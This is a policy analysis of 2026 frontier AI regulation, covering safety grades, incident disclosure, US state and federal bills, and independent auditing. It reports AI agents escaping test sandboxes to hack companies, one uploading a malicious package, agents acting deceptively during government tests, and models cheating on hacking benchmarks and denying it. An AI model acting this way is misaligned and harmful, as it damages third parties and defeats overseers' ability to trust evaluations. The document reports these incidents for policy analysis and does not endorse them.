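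Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that its testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

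CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported another at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online and showed signs of deception during an evaluation by British government testers, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

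The reviewers for the July 2026 Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of the break-ins became public, so the break-ins provide a crude test of their grades. The four developers with break-ins were the top four in the Index. If grades and break-ins were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1 in 126.

This probably happened because the leading companies have the models most capable of breaking into systems and run the most ambitious tests of that ability, rather than because a good grade predicts trouble. A company that never tests hacking agents cannot have one escape from a test. The result still counts against using a high grade to justify lighter checks, since the companies with the best safety reputations had the kind of failure that such checks are meant to catch.

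Their failures also had shared causes. The developers were all testing whether agents could break into systems, and at least OpenAI and Anthropic relied on barriers around their tests that failed. The agents' tendency to cheat is also widespread. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

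In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks and audited every attempt. All but one model cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Cheating accounted for 37.1 percent of all passes. Explicit instructions against cheating and a threat of failure reduced the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful attempts.

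Competition is another shared cause. Researchers told NPR that the leading companies are too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*).

When developers fail for the same reason, an incident at one is evidence about all of them. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, a reviewer had good reason to ask every developer, including those with spotless records, how it isolated its hacking tests. Those with similar test environments may have avoided incidents by luck. Shared causes also make developers more alike, so any one company's history is less useful.

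### Why candid companies look worse

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from the companies that had them. Suppose one developer has five serious incidents in a year and reports four, while another has ten and reports two. A regulator that gave reputational credit for short incident lists would reward the second developer, even though it had twice as many incidents.

Ratings tend to have the opposite bias. Ten of the Index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that publishes more gets a better grade even if its models are no safer. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing, a B+, and also the longest list of disclosed break-ins. Its habit of publishing may partly explain both. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, a company with strong but undocumented practices can score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

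Even if incident reports were mandatory, a regulator would need to know whether companies complied. It would also need to know how many tests each company ran, because four break-ins in 1,000 test runs is 100 times the rate of four in 100,000.

Incidents that outsiders discover are less open to this bias, because the company doesn't choose whether they become known. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July attack before OpenAI did. Such cases also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents a company leaves out, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose outsiders independently discover ten incidents involving one developer's models, and the developer had already reported seven of them. That suggests it reports about 70 percent of its incidents. If it has reported 21 in total, the true number is probably around 30.

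The method assumes that the incidents outsiders find are typical. But outsiders are more likely to notice an attack on a large platform than a brief intrusion that did no damage, and the developer is also more likely to have reported the large attack. The estimate will therefore overstate the share of incidents the developer reports. The method also needs more than one or two independent discoveries per developer, and for most developers outsiders have made none.

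## What AI laws and proposals judge: the company, the model or both

As of early December 2026, most US state AI laws and leading federal bills cover both the company and its models, and they base the amount of scrutiny on the developer's size or the computing power it uses. None is known to offer lighter checks for a clean record, although a regulator with reliable incident counts could reward careful developers more fairly than today's ratings do. Current federal practice is harder to describe because the White House has not published its criteria.

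| Rule | Trigger | What the examiner looks at | Examiner | What a good record earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (New York's and Illinois's laws are similar) | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold | The company's safety framework and its report on each model | The company, with state bodies checking its claims | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14409 and later federal practice | Voluntary participation on paper, a planned frontier release in practice | The model, especially its cyber abilities | Federal agencies | Unknown |
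| September 2026 accord | Voluntary participation | The developer's safety work | Outside auditors whom developers hire | Nothing announced |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Computing power, then revenue and spending | The company's framework, management and safeguards, plus a report on each model | Auditors and licensed verifiers whom developers hire | Nothing in its audit, reporting and assessment duties |
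| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The model, before approval | Independent verifiers, under a federal regulator | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | The model, against government standards, and the company's framework | Government evaluators inside the company | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Development of frontier models | The company and its models, periodically | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | None reported |

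The EU code's exemption for similar models comes closest to rewarding a good track record, but it depends on how the new model compares with an older one, not on the company's conduct.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three together because each relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

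California's version covers the company through its safety framework and each new or substantially modified model through a separate report. A reader can compare the two and ask, for instance, why a company that promised outside testing released a model without any. But the state does not approve either document before the model goes on sale.

New York can fine a company more if it has violated the law before. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation regardless of history. New York's lawmakers treated past failure as a reason for harsher penalties, which is the use of a company's record that the evidence best supports.

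### A voluntary order and a secret test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, describes its three parts as stronger cyber defences for government systems, a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government before release, and more enforcement against criminal misuse. Earlier drafts would have given the government access to certain models for 90 days before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the final order cut that to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing. The order uses "trusted partners" to mean firms with early access, and the term does not excuse a developer from review.

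In practice, the government soon went further than the order. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, with the government approving each customer's access, and later got clearance for a general release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal safety standards, objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) likewise think that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

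A developer facing such a delay may not know what it has to fix. Outsiders cannot tell whether two equally dangerous models were treated the same, or whether a company's reputation made a difference. The FDA's reviewers approved familiar firms' drugs sooner, even though no written rule required it. Something similar could be happening with AI models, and the secrecy would make it almost impossible to detect.

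The government has a good reason to keep its cyber test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide how much risk is acceptable, who makes the decision, how a company can appeal and whether past conduct counts.

The government's independence is also questionable because it buys and uses the technology it reviews. Within days of the order, the president issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. An agency that wants a model for its own work may be tempted to approve it, or to withhold it from others for longer than safety requires.

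In September 2026 the administration added a voluntary accord on outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to a company's records could find problems that a short test of a finished model would miss. But hiring an auditor takes less time than completing an audit, and ARI does not think a healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. The first auditors will probably be inexperienced and chosen by the developers they audit.

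### Size instead of reputation

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. That draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the current version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

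The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows how such a law could focus partly on companies and partly on models. It has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before. The act counts both revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
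| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework, management and safeguards are adequate |

None of these duties becomes lighter after years without an incident. A company can move down a tier only by earning or spending less.

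Tiers based on revenue can exempt new developers from some requirements, even though a cautious reviewer would want to examine them closely because they have no track record. Suppose a new laboratory spends $2 billion of investors' money a year on research and training and has not sold anything yet. Without revenue, it is not a "large" developer under either California's law or the July text, so it would not need to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If it used its model only inside the company, it would not have to publish a report on the model either, because "deploy" in the July text means making a model available to someone else.

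Revenue thresholds are meant to spare start-ups, and the state laws had used one only to decide which companies had heavier duties. The June draft went further by requiring revenue above $50 million before a company counted as a frontier developer at all, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The July text dropped revenue from the lowest tier, which at least brings the invented laboratory's public releases under the law.

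The text also allowed the regulator to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. Raising them would make sense if computing costs fell and ordinary companies began to exceed them. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually need fewer than 10^26 operations. ARI proposes the same starting threshold but would have the regulator adjust it as it becomes a worse guide to capability.

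### Where credit could still enter

The July text does not exempt models that resemble an approved predecessor. It requires a new report only for a "substantial modification", however, so minor changes do not need one. The term covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

That definition could miss a change in the weights themselves. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour, but users still accessed it in the same way. A regulator might treat a similar update as a new model. It might also write criteria that cover the update, since the text gave the government 180 days to define substantial modifications in more detail. Otherwise a developer could retrain a model, change its dangerous tendencies and still rely on the old report.

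The licensed verifier also has some discretion over how often it reports. It must report at least once every six months, but it decides whether to report more often based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing. A verifier could easily come to see a familiar, well-run company as a lower risk and report only at the minimum frequency. The six-month limit keeps this leniency small, but a developer that releases a model every two months would still release three between reports.

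Verifiers would judge whether the company's measures are adequate to make each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected harm is $10 billion. Verifiers would need to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and a company's past releases would provide far more evidence about the benefits than about rare disasters.

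Under the bill, the auditor of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework, but only very large developers are judged on whether the framework is good enough. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass a compliance audit every year without doing much.

### Approval, embedded testers and emergency stops

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in the first week of December 2026, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing. Because approval would apply to a particular model, a company's good safety history could not replace it, though reviewers might still work faster for companies they know.

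Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in the same week. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also covers how a company does its research. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a certain level of human oversight.

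The sponsors explained their reasons when they published an outline in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. She wanted a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". This comes close to rejecting, in principle, the idea of giving companies credit for their reputations. The break-ins of 2026 support her position, since they happened at the companies with the best safety grades.

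Hashim and colleagues say the draft's biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer that released a model every two months would release nine in that time. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also become too comfortable there, as FDA investigators possibly did at factories they visited repeatedly. Rotating evaluators between developers would help, and it would be easy to arrange because there are so few developers.

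Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the version that Politico obtained in October. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess both a company and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any imminent risk that the bill lists. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

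Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The requirement that a risk be imminent is a serious weakness. Safety test results rarely prove that a model is safe or that a disaster is close, so the government would lose most doubtful cases.

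A high legal bar also has an advantage over present practice, because developers would know what the government had to show. ARI proposes a compromise that keeps this advantage but lets officials act on doubtful evidence. A senior official could stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to extend the order, which would also lapse if the court took too long to rule. This would give the government time to investigate without letting it block a model indefinitely for reasons it never states.

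According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July FRONTIER text would also allow emergency orders based on an "imminent catastrophic risk" and require verifiers to refer any such risk to the government.

### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to large AI companies because they think models are a poor basis for deciding what the law covers. One of their reasons is that a law covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power has to define what counts as training. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or try a technique that turns out to be useless. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the computing power used for each of these counts toward the threshold.

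The law could easily end up covering a model in one state but not in the next. Developers would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold. To stop them, regulators would have to audit training runs in detail, which would be expensive and might not make anything safer. A developer's annual spending on AI research is easier to measure.

Timing is a better reason for a company-based rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any dangerous abilities to appear while a model is still in training. That is also when they are hardest to measure. A law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous property could take effect too late, whereas a rule for the company would already apply. US regulators have long supervised banks and insurers at the company level, partly because risky financial products change quickly.

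A well-run company can still build a dangerous model. An inspection of management would not have revealed the sudden jump in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this by accepting that some requirements may concern a model's properties, as long as those requirements belong to a wider regime that also covers the company's other activities. They don't suggest that a good history should replace tests of the model.

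They have more trouble covering small developers. In July 2025 they wrote that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American firms made them. They also warned that automated research might greatly reduce the computing power needed for a frontier model, which would make compute thresholds obsolete. The same change would let a company build a dangerous model while spending less than their suggested threshold of $1 billion a year. A spending threshold probably works for now, but a law would need a way to cover a cheap model if tests showed it was dangerous.

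### Trust but verify

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* report defends California's approach as a way to learn. Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws.

ARI mainly objects that the state laws don't guarantee an adequate framework. A company can change its own commitments whenever it likes, so verification means checking the company against a standard it controls. Several companies weakened their pledges to pause as those pledges became more burdensome.

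Ziosi and colleagues would accept part of this. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to improve its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Their strongest reply is that a bad standard can also do harm, especially if it focuses everyone on outdated dangers. But the argument for waiting weakens as evidence accumulates. They note that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, both of which used to be hypothetical.

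The approach produces data that any future scheme of reputational credit would need. If companies publish comparable reports on every model for several years, researchers can find out whether one model's results predict the next one's and how much developers differ. Removing a single model from the data greatly changes current estimates.

### Testing models and supervising developers

ARI would have the government judge both the company and the model. Its plan covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover the hypothetical laboratory with no sales. It would also apply to models that only the company's staff use.

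Federal teams would test the models. A separate team would continuously examine each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. ARI thinks each kind of check catches failures that the other misses. Testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that its developer did nothing about it, while inspectors can find that a company never ran a test it had promised.

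Under the plan, an incident report or a whistleblower's complaint can trigger an extra examination, but a clean history does not cancel a scheduled one. The level of safety that federal standards require could rise from one review to the next but could never fall.

That ratchet could affect incentives in a way ARI doesn't discuss. If a developer demonstrates a better safeguard, the government may make it compulsory for everyone. A company that can afford the safeguard might welcome this, since its rivals would have to pay for it too. Another might keep quiet about a promising method to avoid being bound by it. A limited reward for sharing methods, such as a faster decision, could reduce this secrecy without removing any tests.

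Continuous supervision can fail. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI regulator would need good access, the power to stop a release and the will to use that power. ARI's plan partly addresses this by requiring developers to write the conditions for stopping development or deployment into their own frameworks, so the regulator would enforce a limit set in advance.

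Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for federal assessments, warned that a requirement to pass them would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. If CAISI could not keep up with every release, it would have to delay models or let some through with little scrutiny. It would be most tempted to let models through when the developer had a good reputation, so a shortage of testers could lead CAISI to give credit for reputation even though lawmakers had not voted for that.

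### Levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for describing how thorough an outside audit is. They defined frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims, and assessment of their systems and practices, by third parties with deep access to confidential information. They thought public disclosure alone was not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret the rest.

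Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits of particular systems, at the first level, to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommended the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

A level describes how much confidence the audit can justify. A careless company could get a terrible report from a very thorough audit, while a careful one may have had only a brief check. People can easily mistake the level for a safety rating once a company puts "Level 2" in an advertisement. Investors treated AAA credit ratings as one grade of safety even when the rating agencies knew much less about mortgage securities than about companies. Auditors could reduce the confusion by always publishing the level with the findings, the date and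 the model versions covered.

The assurance levels could also make reputational credit more transparent, because a regulator that wanted to treat a developer more leniently would have to say openly that it was accepting a lower level of assurance. The highest level would be most useful where a developer's record is weakest as evidence, since a company that is deceiving its auditors will usually have a clean record.

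### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Private verification appeals to people who doubt that government can keep up with AI. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argued that any attempt to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged would fail. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competing verifiers could try different methods, and a good one could replace its tests once models learned to recognise them.

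It may be hard to create much of a market with so few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories and suggested that government assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. Freedman's side could answer that the number of assessments will grow even if the number of companies doesn't. ARI accepts this point and expects more fine-tuned versions, agents and kinds of risk to examine. It thinks the government will run short of time before expertise. Private help therefore makes sense, but the government need not leave the whole task to private firms from the start.

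The drafts try to protect verifiers' independence in different ways. The July FRONTIER text let developers choose and pay their compliance auditors, but it banned payments that depended on the results and barred either side from having a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on payment. These rules prevent a crude form of bribery, but a developer that dislikes an auditor's results can still hire a different one the next year.

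Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep that client for five more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the verifier an average of $15 million in future revenue, even though the fee for the report is fixed. The verifier no longer has this financial reason to soften its report if the government assigns verifiers for a set term and the developer cannot replace them.

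The FRONTIER text relied on licences to create the opposite incentive. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards against catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give verifiers a reason to look hard for problems, but also to recommend every precaution they can think of, much as rating agencies issued more false warnings after Congress increased their legal risks. Because catastrophes are rare, a lax verifier might keep its licence for many years before a failure exposed it.

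Liability could put more pressure on developers if lawmakers do not weaken it in exchange for verification. The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Some proposals for private verification offer a "safe harbour", which protects a company from lawsuits if it has passed an assessment. A favourable report would then become a kind of licence, as ratings did, and would be valuable to the developer even if it was wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences. A court still cannot take more from a company than the company has.

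ARI's plan introduces private verifiers in three phases. At first, the government does all the examinations. Once enough accredited verifiers exist for a type of risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer gets two examinations, one by the government and one by a verifier it chooses. In the last phase, the developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns a second. The government keeps doing a share of the examinations, and it alone decides whether a developer's framework is adequate. It also inspects the verifiers' work, following the model of the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

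Two verifiers are most useful when they work differently. If the chosen verifier misses 40 percent of serious defects and the assigned one misses 20 percent, together they miss only 8 percent, provided their mistakes are independent. If they run the same published tests, the chosen verifier may find nothing that the assigned one missed, in which case together they still miss 20 percent. A regulator should therefore require them to design at least some of their tests separately and to submit their findings before seeing each other's.
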